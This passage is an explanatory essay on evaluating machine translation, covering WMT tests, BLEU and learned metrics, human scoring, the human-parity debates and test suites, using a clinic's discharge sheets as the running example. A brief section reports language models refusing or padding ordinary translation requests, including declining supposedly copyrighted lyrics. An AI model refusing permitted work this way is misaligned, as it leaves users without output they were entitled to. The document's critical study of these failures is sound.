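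Human judging is expensive, so for most language pairs the organisers had people judge only half of the text, and they picked the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. This is a sensible way to rank systems in a competition, but it suits the clinic less well. If every system mistranslated a sentence in the same way, their translations would look alike, and the judges would be less likely to see that sentence.

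### Instructions and corrected references in 2026

For this year's test, WMT planned to attach instructions to each text, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or leave a web page's formatting codes intact. Judges would count a failure to follow them as a translation error. This is closer to how people use language models now. The clinic, for example, might tell its system to leave drug names in English, and would want to know whether the system did so. WMT also planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, whereas in 2025 it had used automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge.

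The change to the references was more awkward. WMT encouraged its translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and planned to have no human references for many language pairs. In its instructions for a related task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) describes this year's references as machine translations that people had corrected, or that a program had selected and reviewed. It calls the automatic kind "pseudo-references".

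A corrected machine translation may keep the system's wording and any errors the translator missed. If the draft left out a warning and the translator didn't notice, a program comparing other translations with this reference might penalize those that include the warning. It might also favour systems whose wording resembles the draft's. A pseudo-reference is riskier still, because a person may never have checked it.

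This harms the main results less than one might expect, because they come from human judges who can check the translations against the source. References written from scratch weren't always good either. Kocmi and colleagues note that high-quality translations are hard to get even from professionals, and that their agencies' work varied between languages. WMT also labels each reference as human, corrected or automatic, so researchers can account for the difference. A buyer should ask how the references in a vendor's test were produced, and particularly whether the vendor used its own system to draft them.

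### A private test for the clinic

The clinic could look up its system in WMT's results, but it might not find its language. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 list includes translation from English into Spanish or Somali, for example. The results also don't cover discharge sheets, because Kocmi and colleagues chose domains that judges without specialist knowledge could follow and left out medicine, law and patents. The texts that most need testing often require specialist knowledge to assess.

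The clinic's staff write new discharge sheets every day, so it has plenty of test material. It could set aside every English sheet from the next few weeks, remove anything that identifies a patient, and draw 200 at random. New sheets are safer to use than old ones because the vendor has already received the old ones for translation. If anyone corrected those translations in the vendor's software, the vendor may have both the source texts and good translations of them.

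A random sample is the right basis for estimating how often the system fails, but it may contain few of the sheets that worry the staff most. They could add a batch of 50 difficult sheets, such as those with several drugs or a dose that changes each week, and should report the results for each batch separately. Combining the results would make the system look worse than it is in ordinary use and make it hard to compare with a system tested on a different mixture.

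Someone would then translate all 250 sheets with the same service, settings and instructions that the staff use, and record the date and model version. Translating the sheets is cheap. For WMT's main test in 2025, the organisers paid about $251 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations and $32 for GPT-4.1's, across all the language pairs.

The main expense is a competent reader's time. The clinic doesn't need reference translations, because its pharmacist can compare each output directly with the English. If it wants references to compare several systems more cheaply, it should commission them from a translator who works without machine translation and hasn't seen any of the outputs.

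Before they see the results, the staff should decide what counts as failure, such as a single reversed instruction or changed dose. Otherwise, they may be tempted to excuse errors in a system they have already paid for. When comparing two systems, they should also hide the systems' names from the pharmacist.

If the system fails, the vendor will ask to see the errors. The clinic can show them, but it can't use those sheets again as a hidden test, because the vendor could fix just those sentences, much as the Georgetown team wrote dictionary entries for the sentences it planned to show. The clinic should draw new sheets for the next test, and do the same whenever the vendor changes the model.

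### Unfamiliar texts and rare errors

If the clinic keeps its test secret and the system does well, the staff can be confident that it hasn't memorized the answers. The test is valid even if the system trained on thousands of similar discharge sheets, because that is a legitimate way to get better at translating them.

A hidden test can still differ from the clinic's work. Translating a newspaper opinion piece well is little evidence that a system can translate dosage instructions. The clinic's own sample can also become outdated. If the hospital opens a cancer ward next spring, the staff there will write about drugs and side effects that appeared on none of the 250 sheets.

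Rare errors are a problem even when the sample is perfectly representative. Suppose the system makes a critical error in one sheet in a thousand. The probability that a random sample of 200 sheets contains no such error is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

The clinic would therefore get a clean result about four times in five, even if the pharmacist never missed an error. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, it would need to check about 3,000 sheets. At ten minutes a sheet, this would take the pharmacist 500 hours.

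The same arithmetic applies to WMT's much larger operation. If a discharge sheet is about 300 words long, the 37,000 words that most systems translated from English in 2025 equal roughly 120 sheets, and people judged only half of them. If the clinic is mainly afraid of a few known errors, such as a lost "not" or a changed dose, it can look for them with less work by using sentences written to provoke them.

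## Scoring translations and comparing them with human work

After a hidden test, someone has to score the translations. At the clinic, one pharmacist could score all 250 sheets. But a developer who changes a system every week can't pay translators to reread everything each time, and WMT's organisers had 60 systems to score in 2025. They and most developers therefore rely heavily on automatic metrics, programs that score translations. The clinic's vendor will probably quote such a score in its brochure, so the staff need to know how well it matches the opinion of someone who reads both languages.

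### Counting shared words

For many years the standard metric was BLEU, the measure in Kocyigit and colleagues' contamination experiment. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002. A program takes every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the output and works out what fraction of each kind also occurs in the reference. If those fractions are p₁ to p₄, the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

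BP, the brevity penalty, stops a system from scoring well by translating only the words it is most likely to get right. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the output. The program also counts a repeated word only as many times as it appears in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by writing "the the the".

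Suppose a system is translating a warning into English, and the reference is "do not take this tablet with alcohol". The system drops a word and produces "do take this tablet with alcohol". All six of its words are in the reference, as are four of its five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. The output is one word short, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7/6), or about 0.846:

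BLEU ≈ 0.846 × (1 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.667)^(1/4) ≈ 0.67

Another system produces "avoid alcohol while on these tablets", which is safe advice. It shares only the word "alcohol" with the reference, so p₂, p₃ and p₄ are all 0, which makes its score 0. The dangerous translation would score 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

BLEU can use several references at once, but extra references don't always help. If the clinic added "avoid alcohol while taking these tablets" as a second reference, the safe translation would differ from it by only one word. It would still score 0, because that word falls in the middle and leaves no matching sequence of four words.

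BLEU's inventors meant it to score whole tests. The program normally pools its counts over all the sentences before calculating a score, so one correct translation that is worded differently from the reference lowers the total only slightly. Every system loses points this way, and much of the loss cancels out when the scores are used to rank systems.

Counting matches can be a good way to rank translation systems. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) ranked 30 of the systems in this year's WMT test with chrF, a metric that counts matching sequences of characters, and compared the result with the ranking from human judges. When chrF used human translations as references, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.82, meaning they put roughly 91% of pairs of systems in the same order.

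The clinic instead needs to know whether a system loses the word "not". *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) measured how metrics react to such changes by altering the reference translations while keeping the machine translations fixed. Reversing a negation in the reference lowered the chrF score by about 5 points out of 100 on average, while adding a neighbouring sentence from the same document lowered it by 13. The chrF score is based on counting characters and does not account for some mattering more than others.

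### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Learned metrics are designed to compare meaning as well as wording. Their developers collect translations that people have rated, then train a neural network to predict the rating from the source, the output and usually a reference. The network turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists even if they share few words. A learned metric would probably give "avoid alcohol while on these tablets" a good score. Two widely used examples are Google's MetricX and the COMET family.

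Some learned metrics work without a reference, which researchers call quality estimation. Developers can also use a general language model as a judge by giving it the source and the translation and asking for a list of errors and a score. For its automatic ranking in 2025, WMT combined two such judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with MetricX and two metrics from the COMET family.

A learned metric is likely to be weakest in languages for which its developers had few examples. Kocmi and colleagues did not use language models to score the Bhojpuri and Maasai references, because nobody had established that such scores were reliable in those languages. For Icelandic, Command A scored the human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, while human judges put it 20 points ahead of the best machine translation. The organisers suspect that Command A underrates Icelandic, which its developers had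 not optimised it for. If the clinic's patients speak a language with little written material online, a learned score may be worse evidence than the vendor realises.

Mistakes in a reference can mislead learned metrics too. Kim, Park and Kim replaced names in the references with other names of the same type, a mistake a tired translator might make. MetricX and xCOMET, the two strongest metrics they tested, gave a higher score with the wrong reference than with the right one about a quarter of the time. Across the eight metrics in the study, these swaps reversed the order of as many as 8 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine systems.

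Even with perfect references, a metric that ranks systems reasonably well can judge a single text poorly. Kanojia and colleagues tested three learned metrics, none of which uses references, on translations that people had judged for WMT in 2025. Given two translations of the same passage, the metrics agreed with the human preference only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

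### How people score translations

Researchers test the metrics against human judgement, so it matters how the judges work. In 2025 WMT used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for 14 of its 16 human-judged language pairs. A judge reads the source and the translation, highlights each error, and marks it as minor or major. The judge then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Highlighting the errors first makes it harder to give a translation a high score just because it reads smoothly.

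For English into Korean and Japanese into Chinese, WMT used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The scheme that novices used reliably in Mariana, Cox and Melby's study of student translations is based on the same framework. An MQM judge also classifies each error, for example as a mistranslation, an omission or a grammar error. The overall score comes from a formula rather than from the judge. The formula adds up the errors, weighting each by its severity, as the American Translators Association's graders do with their points. The weights vary between versions, and Kanojia and colleagues use 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one.

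Suppose the pharmacist applies those weights to a 300-word discharge sheet. She finds four clumsy phrases, a mistranslated clinic name that would send patients to the wrong desk, and a missing "not" in the instructions about tablets. If she marks these as four minor errors, one major and one critical, the score is

(4 × 1) + (1 × 5) + (1 × 10) = 19

The total of 19 points works out to 6.3 per 100 words, and lower scores are better. A sheet whose only errors were 19 clumsy phrases would also get 19 points, although a patient could follow it safely. ESA has only two grades, so the pharmacist could mark the missing "not" no higher than major, the same grade as the clinic's name.

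Both methods were built to compare systems, and a weighted total is reasonable for that. The clinic has a stricter requirement, so it should ask the pharmacist to report the number of sheets with a critical error separately from any average. MQM makes this easy because the judge has already recorded the type and severity of each error. ESA is quicker, so it allows more judging for the same money, but it records less detail. Kanojia and colleagues count 561,481 error spans marked by judges in WMT's 2026 evaluation, and the published data do not give the type of any of them.

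### Systems tuned to the metric

Developers use metrics to improve translations as well as to measure progress. They can have a system write several translations and keep the one with the highest score, or train it to produce more translations like the high-scoring ones. Either method can work if the metric is good, but it can also produce translations that score well because of the metric's mistakes.

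In WMT's 2025 results, automatic metrics and human judges disagreed sharply about Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a 7-billion-parameter model. It came first in the automatic ranking in all but one language pair, yet Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges found it considerably worse than the top systems. The gap was widest in Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked first automatically but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100.

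A score of 3.2 suggests that something was wrong with nearly all of the output. Perhaps the system wrote in standard Arabic, which a metric might accept but a judge looking for the Egyptian dialect would reject. The system did better elsewhere, reaching the top group among smaller open models in ten language pairs. Its developers had used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse translations. If a metric decides which translation is better, the model learns the metric's biases along with whatever it measures correctly.

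When the organisers released the automatic results to entrants, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the scores might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose between them. Eleven teams reported using one such technique, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate translation using the others as references and keeps the one with the best score.

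A little statistics explains why choosing by score disappoints. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a translation plus a random error that averages zero. If quality and error both follow a bell curve and are independent, the expected quality of a translation with score s is

expected quality = m + [V_Q / (V_Q + V_E)] × (s − m)

Here m is the average quality of the candidates, V_Q is the variance of their quality, and V_E is the variance of the metric's error. If the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores 10 points above m is, on average, only 5 points better than m. When all the candidates are good, as when someone uses a metric to choose among the best modern systems, V_Q is small and most of the winner's lead is luck.

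Real errors are worse than random ones because a system can repeat them. Kanojia and colleagues encountered this problem while preparing references for WMT's 2026 test, which had no human references for ten language pairs. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under several sets of instructions, producing up to 26 candidates per document, and used reference-free metrics to pick the best. The selected translations included 145 in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The Russian was fluent, and the metrics scored it above correct Kazakh.

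The researchers tried choosing the candidate that agreed best with other leading candidates. This removed fewer than half of the winning translations that were in the wrong language, because when several models had mistakenly produced Russian, their translations agreed with one another. This is Goldman's problem of experts who follow one another. The researchers then used a simple language identification program to subtract points from any candidate that seemed to be in the wrong language, and no wrong-language documents remained.

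Translations in the right language were not always good, though. In the human scores WMT released, the finished references came within about two points of the strongest entrants where the metric had chosen a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where it had chosen one by a smaller open model, usually one built for translation, the references scored 14 to 17 points below the strongest entrants on the same passages. Harder texts don't explain the difference, because the strongest entrants scored about the same on both groups of passages.

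TranslateGemma, one of the small models, had the best average MetricX score of all seven. Human judges gave its translations 54 points out of 100 on the documents where the program chose them, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5 on the documents where it was chosen. Kanojia and colleagues note that developers may have tuned some of the models on the same families of metrics. That would explain why the small models scored so much better than their translations deserved, although the experiment can't separate this from other weaknesses in the metric.

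When a vendor quotes a metric, the clinic should ask how the vendor used it during development. A COMET score is fairly good evidence if the vendor calculated it once, after finishing the system. It is weaker evidence if the vendor trained the system to raise it, because the score can then rise more than translation quality does. Using a different metric for the final test reduces the problem but may not remove it, because developers train many learned metrics on the same human ratings.

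### When judges disagree

Human judges need checking too. According to Kocmi and colleagues, agreement between judges in 2025 ranged from 0.17 in one language pair to 0.96 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. At 0.17, a system's position depends heavily on who judged it. When the organisers took a second look at the annotations for English into Serbian, several results changed, so a reader who had relied on the original ranking would have been misled about some of the systems.

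Competent judges can disagree about whether a literal phrase is an error. But judges can also be careless or tired, or secretly use machine translation themselves. WMT mixes attention checks into the judges' work to catch some of this. The clinic could do something similar by giving two pharmacists the same 50 sheets and comparing their lists of critical errors. If one finds five and the other finds none, the clinic should settle the difference before it uses either list to judge the system.

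For 2026, WMT also planned contrastive evaluation, in which a judge sees several translations of the same text together. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) sets out a method of this kind. Judges are more likely to notice omissions this way, for example when a warning appears in three translations but not the fourth. They could also become harsher about small differences in style, which stand out more side by side.

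The choice of scoring method can change which translation ranks first. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ESA with its own scoring procedure, RATE, on the same eight sets of translations, one of them human. Human judges using WMT's version of ESA gave the highest overall scores to a system called Dubformer, while those using RATE gave the highest scores to the human translation. When the researchers ranked the translations by weighted errors instead, Dubformer came first under RATE and the human translation came first under WMT's ESA.

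Even the way scores are averaged can change a ranking. When Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the 2026 scores, their set of references came 13th of 44 if they averaged over passages, but 20th if they first averaged within each document. The ranks differed because their references did worst on speech, which made up 20% of the passages but 66% of the documents. WMT showed judges each speech transcript as a single passage, while a software document could contain up to 37.

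Both averages are correct, but a vendor who can choose between them will be tempted to publish the better one. Someone who translates subtitles may care more about the speech results. Neither average is what the clinic needs, because nobody has tested the system on discharge sheets.

### Has machine translation reached human quality?

Human parity is the claim that a system's translations are judged no worse than those of professional translators under a stated test. The claim is attractive in medicine because a hospital that would accept a professional's translation could then apparently accept the machine's.

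In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their best systems had reached human parity on news sentences from WMT's 2017 test. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, without knowing which were human. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the human and machine scores, and its best systems met that definition.

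Two groups soon retested the same translations. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the human and machine versions, both as single sentences and as whole documents. When judging the adequacy of single sentences, the translators preferred the machine version 50% of the time and the human version 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With whole documents, they preferred the human version 52% of the time and the machine version 37%. This makes sense because a judge who sees only one sentence can't tell whether it fits the rest of the document.

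*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral, Sheila Castilho, Ke Hu and Andy Way, re-examined a test that had compared Microsoft's systems with human translators. Half of the test's Chinese text was translationese, meaning that it had been translated from English. When Toral and colleagues used only text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine translations. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human from machine work. The human translations used for comparison with Microsoft's systems also contained faults.

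The Microsoft systems were much better than earlier ones, and the crowd workers' scores were genuine. But these retests showed that the finding of "no significant difference" depended on short extracts, easy source texts and judges who missed errors. It is also a weak standard, because a team that tests fewer translations is less likely to find a significant difference.

Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). In WMT's 2020 test, crowd workers had rated some systems as highly as human translators. Freitag's team had professional translators use MQM to mark errors in the same translations, with the whole document in view. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, and their ratings put the systems in a substantially different order. Some learned automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than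 the crowd workers did.

WMT soon adopted professional MQM judging for some language pairs, and the human lead didn't last. Kim and colleagues checked how the human references ranked in those results. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 the four references across three pairs ranked 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th. These judges were professionals looking for specific errors, so the objections to the 2018 claim are much weaker here.

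Depending on the language pair, judges found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference translations. Part of the decline in the human ranking may therefore reflect which agency did the work. The comparison is still relevant even though the translators weren't the best in the world, because a client who hires an agency also gets ordinary professional work, including its errors.

In 2025, how human translations scored against machine translations depended heavily on the language. Kocmi and colleagues put systems into groups whose scores they could tell apart, and human references reached the top group in 6 of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above the other models in 14 of 16 pairs. The human references for Icelandic and Japanese were alone in the top group, while the Russian one was in the third group and the Serbian one in the fourth.

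The organisers caution that the agencies' work was uneven and that the difficult texts were hard for human translators too. In some comparisons, the humans had an advantage. For example, translators working from Czech speech corrected the automatic transcript against the video before translating, while a system that used only the transcript had to translate the uncorrected version.

The latest evidence is more favorable to human translators. Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores from WMT's 2026 evaluation in more than one way, and translations that people wrote from scratch came first among 44 entries each time. Machine translations that people had corrected came second or eighth, depending on the average. GPT-5.5 came eighth in another of their calculations.

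This does not mean that people have overtaken the machines again. Human translations of either kind appeared in only 6 of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues analysed. Three of those were from English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where the human reference had already reached the top group a year earlier. Judges also scored different systems on different sets of passages, so the overall ranking is only a rough guide. It seems safe to conclude that good human translation still beats the best systems in some languages, but that buyers can no longer assume it does in others.

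*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic metric that ranked machine translations corrected by humans highest, with an average position of 1.3 across language pairs, and human translations written from scratch in the middle of the table, at 13.3. FACET's developers suggested that it might reward polished text over first drafts, and left the question to the human judges. The judges preferred the translations written from scratch, which suggests that FACET undervalues wording that doesn't resemble a machine's, though the two rankings covered somewhat different sets of languages.

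### What parity would mean for the clinic

Like any other test result, a parity result applies only to the language direction and kind of text tested. It also depends on which human translators the vendor used for comparison. A single translator working quickly sets a lower standard than a translator and a reviser working to ISO 17100, and the clinic would presumably want the higher standard for instructions about medicines.

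Two systems with the same average score can also differ in how bad their worst translations are, which matters because patients are more likely to be harmed by the worst sheets than by average ones. Kanojia and colleagues found that their references did about as well as human work on news and software but fell behind on other texts, mainly because more passages failed. Judges gave fewer than 50 points to 15% of the passages in the references, compared with 11% of the machine translations that people had corrected.

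Critical errors are rarer still, so a sample of 200 sheets can hide a difference between translators and a system just as it can hide one system's errors. Suppose professional translators make a critical error in one discharge sheet in a thousand, and the system makes one in three sheets in a thousand. The clinic has 200 sheets translated both ways and asks the pharmacist to check them all. The chance that she finds no critical error in either set, even if she never misses one, is

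0.999^200 × 0.997^200 ≈ 0.45

Nearly half the time, the system would look just as safe as the translators. But over a year of 10,000 sheets, the clinic could expect ten dangerous sheets from the translators and thirty from the system.

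## Using test suites to look for particular errors

Two systems can have the same average score even if one of them sometimes tells patients to do the opposite of what the doctor wrote. Suppose the pharmacist again gives 1 point for a minor error and 10 for a critical one. System A makes four minor errors per sheet on average and no critical ones. System B makes only 3.9 minor errors per sheet, but it drops a "not" in one sheet in a hundred. Their average scores are

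A: 4.0 × 1 = 4.0 points per sheet

B: (3.9 × 1) + (0.01 × 10) = 4.0 points per sheet

Over a year of 10,000 sheets, system B would reverse an instruction for about a hundred patients.

Suppose system B drops the "not" only in sentences like "Do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor tells you to." One sheet in twenty contains such a sentence, and the system gets one in five of these sentences wrong. A pharmacist who reads sheets at random needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding one of these errors. If she tests only "do not ... unless" sentences, she needs 14 sentences, because the chance that the system gets all 14 right is 0.8^14 ≈ 0.04.

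A test suite is a set of test cases built to expose particular kinds of error. Results are reported for each case or kind of case, as well as any average. In its call for suites, WMT (2026) warns that serious flaws can become "hidden in the average". The problem grows as systems improve. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a human evaluation of one system on WMT's tests from 2024 and 2026. In languages with plenty of training data, the older test was nearly solved. Errors were becoming rare, so differences in an automatic score depended more on which wordings the metric scored highly.

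### From test suites to challenge sets

Margaret King and Kirsten Falkedal proposed this kind of testing in 1990, in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, with a prospective buyer much like the clinic in mind. Ordinary texts mix many difficulties together, so it may be unclear which one caused a bad translation. A short sentence written around a single difficulty makes the cause easier to identify.

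Pierre Isabelle, Colin Cherry and George Foster revived the idea for neural systems in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017). They wrote 108 English sentences, each testing a point where French differs from English, and attached a yes-or-no question to each. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", judges decided whether the French verb agreed with "calls". A neural system and an older statistical one had BLEU scores less than half a point apart on an ordinary test. On the challenge set, the neural system got 53% of the sentences right and the statistical one got 32%.

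### How WMT runs its test suites

WMT added test suites to its annual test in 2018. Anyone can submit one, and this year's procedure had five steps:

1. By 4 June, suite authors sent the organisers their source texts, with reference translations if they had any.
2. By 18 June, the organisers mixed these texts into the general test and released everything to the developers.
3. By 2 July, the developers translated the combined texts and returned the output.
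4. By 16 July, the organisers separated out the suite translations and sent them to the suites' authors.
5. The authors scored their own cases by whatever method they chose and wrote a paper about the results.

Kocmi told entrants that they all had to translate the test suites, but that the human evaluation behind the general ranking would not use them. A small team can therefore test dozens of systems without paying to run any of them. Developers who want to win also have little reason to prepare for a suite, which probably makes the results more trustworthy. But each suite has its own scoring method, so results from different suites are hard to compare.

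### The six suites of 2025

WMT (2025) called for test suites under the title "Help us break LLMs vol. 2" (LLMs are large language models). Kocmi and colleagues summarise the six suites that took part, all of which tested translation from English.

| Suite | Into | Size | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFKI | Russian | 465 test items; 5,553 segments submitted | Even the best systems struggled where a sentence needed rephrasing |
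| EEA Terminology | Icelandic | 300 sentences by one count, 256 by another | Systems had substantial difficulty with the terms of European regulations |
| GENDER1PERSON | Russian, Serbian | 1,000 product reviews for each language | Most systems preferred to make the writer male |
| IITP-legal | Hindi | 5,000 sentences | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Llama 4 Maverick scored best |
| RoCS-MT v2 | 12 languages | 59,340 segments | Systems differed widely on misspelt and informal text |
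| SportsEval | Icelandic | 300 passages containing 971 terms | Systems had considerable difficulty with sports vocabulary |

The Hindi suite does the least to test for the particular errors that matter to the clinic. It uses legal sentences chosen by word frequency and scores the translations with six automatic metrics. The resulting ranking of systems on legal text is useful, but it doesn't show whether any system turned "shall not" into "shall".

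The suite from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, gives much more detail. Its 465 hand-written items cover 55 linguistic phenomena and resemble exercises for student translators. The systems made mistakes typical of beginners, such as keeping English word order, misusing verb forms and translating set phrases too rigidly. Error rates were also high for proper names, specialised terms and semantic roles, meaning who does what to whom. A discharge sheet that confuses "the nurse will call you" with "call the nurse" contains a semantic role error.

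GENDER1PERSON tests whether a system favours one gender across many translations, a pattern that no single translation could reveal. An English reviewer who writes "I bought this" doesn't reveal their gender, but a Russian translator has to choose between a masculine verb, *kupil*, and a feminine one, *kupila*. Either is acceptable in one review, so a judge would have no error to mark. Across 1,000 reviews, the suite gives each system a score from −100, if every writer is translated as female, to 100, if every writer is translated as male. Most systems leaned towards men and none towards women. In each language, seven systems scored between −10 and 10, the range GENDER1PERSON defines as balanced.

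But separate results for the ten product categories showed that even the balanced systems were biased, in different directions for different products. A system that made every reviewer of power tools male and every reviewer of make-up female would score 0 if there were equal numbers of each. A suite's total can hide errors just as a general score can, so it is worth asking for the breakdown.

RoCS-MT tests how well systems translate text from the forum site Reddit, with its spelling errors, missing vowels and home-made acronyms. It pairs each text with a version written in standard English, which helps researchers trace a bad translation to a particular oddity. In earlier years, larger commercial models translated such text better than many other systems did, and in 2025 the systems still varied widely in how they handled it. This matters to a clinic that also wants to translate patients'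 replies.

### How far the rankings moved

For English into Russian, human judges ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first in WMT's general test. It came joint first on DFKI's suite and fourth on GENDER1PERSON, but thirteenth on RoCS-MT. Command A's WMT version was sixth with the human judges and 34th on GENDER1PERSON, while Yandex's system was eighth with the judges and joint first on DFKI's suite. For Icelandic, the best system on European regulatory terms was ONLINE-G, an online service that the organisers hadn't selected for human judging.

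Kocmi and colleagues attribute the changes on RoCS-MT to its unusual texts, on which some otherwise good systems did poorly. The metric may also have contributed. The RoCS-MT scores come from COMETKiwi, a reference-free metric from the COMET family, and the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT, which won in Russian, Serbian and Icelandic, had used another COMET metric as a training signal. Shy-hunyuan-MT had also done better with WMT's automatic metrics than with its human judges. Gemini's thirteenth place could therefore reflect the metric as much as the misspellings. People would have to judge the same Reddit translations to settle the question.

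The changes on the other suites are easier to believe, because a pass-or-fail rule or a count of masculine verbs is less open to this kind of bias. Kocmi and colleagues still advise reading the combined tables with caution, since the suites differ in size and method and small differences in rank may be due to chance. A buyer can reasonably conclude that the overall winner may not be the best system for a particular kind of text.

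### Refusals, additions and inventions

Language models make some errors that older systems rarely made. The programme of this October's conference, reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists eight new test suites, on subjects including Korean game text, legal terms in different varieties of German, and gender bias in translating Turkish job titles. One of them, Lisa Vasileva's *"I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That"*, covers refusal, hallucination and overgeneration (output that goes beyond the translation).

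*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) looked for such errors in translations from WMT's 2024 test into Chinese, Russian and Japanese. In most of the faulty passages, the model refused to translate or added an explanation of its translation. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) gives examples from models of that period. Claude 3.5 declined to translate a text it treated as copyrighted lyrics and offered a summary. In other cases, a model returned a request for more context.

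Models often wrote their refusals in the target language, which the clinic's staff can't read, so staff could print a refusal on the hospital's letterhead and hand it to a patient as instructions. The patient would probably notice the problem and come back to ask, which is still much better than getting a wrong dose.

Hallucinations are more dangerous because they can look like translations. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* covers an October 2025 paper in which Alibaba's researchers built a new test for hallucinations. Many models had hallucination rates near zero on existing tests, yet the researchers found that even top models hallucinated frequently. Both results can be true if the older tests contained few of the texts that provoke hallucination.

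Hallucination rates vary greatly by language. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models' translations into English from several languages with little digital text. Hallucinations were common in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, especially in medical conversations, where in many cases a model's whole output was invented. Some of the invented text was on the right topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and a nurse would be most likely to believe this kind. Average scores would have been enough to reveal the problem here, since the worst systems had BLEU scores of around 10. Test suites are more useful when a system is good enough that people have stopped checking it.

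### Errors that nobody thought of

A test suite can reveal only the kinds of error it was designed to test for. If the clinic had never suspected that "do not ... unless" might cause errors, it might have tested fifty plain "do not" sentences and found nothing wrong with system B.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Last Translation Benchmark* that building test suites around linguistic phenomena depends on already knowing what is difficult. They instead invited speakers of many languages to submit anything that leading systems got wrong. By September they had accepted 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Each has a correct human translation and one or more verification rules for what any translation must get right. An example qualified only if all but two of up to ten systems broke a rule and a second speaker agreed that the test was fair.

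One of the English sentences is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with *sestry*, a feminine word, although the nurses must be men. The checker's rule for this example is to look for that mistake. With that rule, a language model can often check for the mistake correctly even if it wouldn't notice it unprompted.

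Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but it satisfied all the rules in only 37% to 44% of cases, depending on which model checked the translations. General-purpose AI judges, working without the rules, found much less wrong. One of them, Qwen 3.7 Plus, gave GPT-5.6 Sol's translations an average of 90 out of 100 and the human translations 82. When given the rules, the same model passed 99.8% of the human translations and 32% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

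These pass rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because contributors chose examples that the models got wrong, and needed about ten attempts to find each one they submitted. It is also debatable how serious the failures are. When 22 bilingual annotators scored a sample without seeing the rules, human translations averaged 81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 77. After they saw the rules, the gap widened to 91 against 68. The rules may have helped the annotators notice real errors they had missed, or may have made small faults seem important. The first explanation would be much more plausible for a reversed dose than for a lost pun.

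The models could usually avoid the errors when told about them. When Zouhar and colleagues included the rules in the translation request, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13%. Some rules nearly give away the answer, so the 90% overstates the models' ability. A clinic that knows its system mishandles a certain construction may still be able to reduce the problem by mentioning it in the instructions, and can then rerun the suite to check.

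Another remedy is to have a computer search for difficult texts. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a text, the system under test translates it, and the model uses the result to write a harder one. Texts that were hard for one system also tended to be hard for others. A search like this can try far more sentences than a committee could, but it depends on an automatic judgement of which translations are bad. *Last Translation Benchmark* objects that such methods often produce unnatural text. The clinic has little reason to care whether a system fails on a sentence that no doctor would write.

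No method can guarantee a complete list, but a suite doesn't have to start complete, because its maintainers can add every new failure they discover. Programmers likewise write a permanent test for each bug they fix, so that they will notice if it comes back. DFKI has extended its suite for successive WMT tests, and the *Last Translation Benchmark* continues to accept examples. A growing suite is particularly useful when a vendor replaces the model behind a service, since the clinic can check within a day whether any known failure has returned, though the new model may also fail in new ways.

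### Bad scoring and public answers

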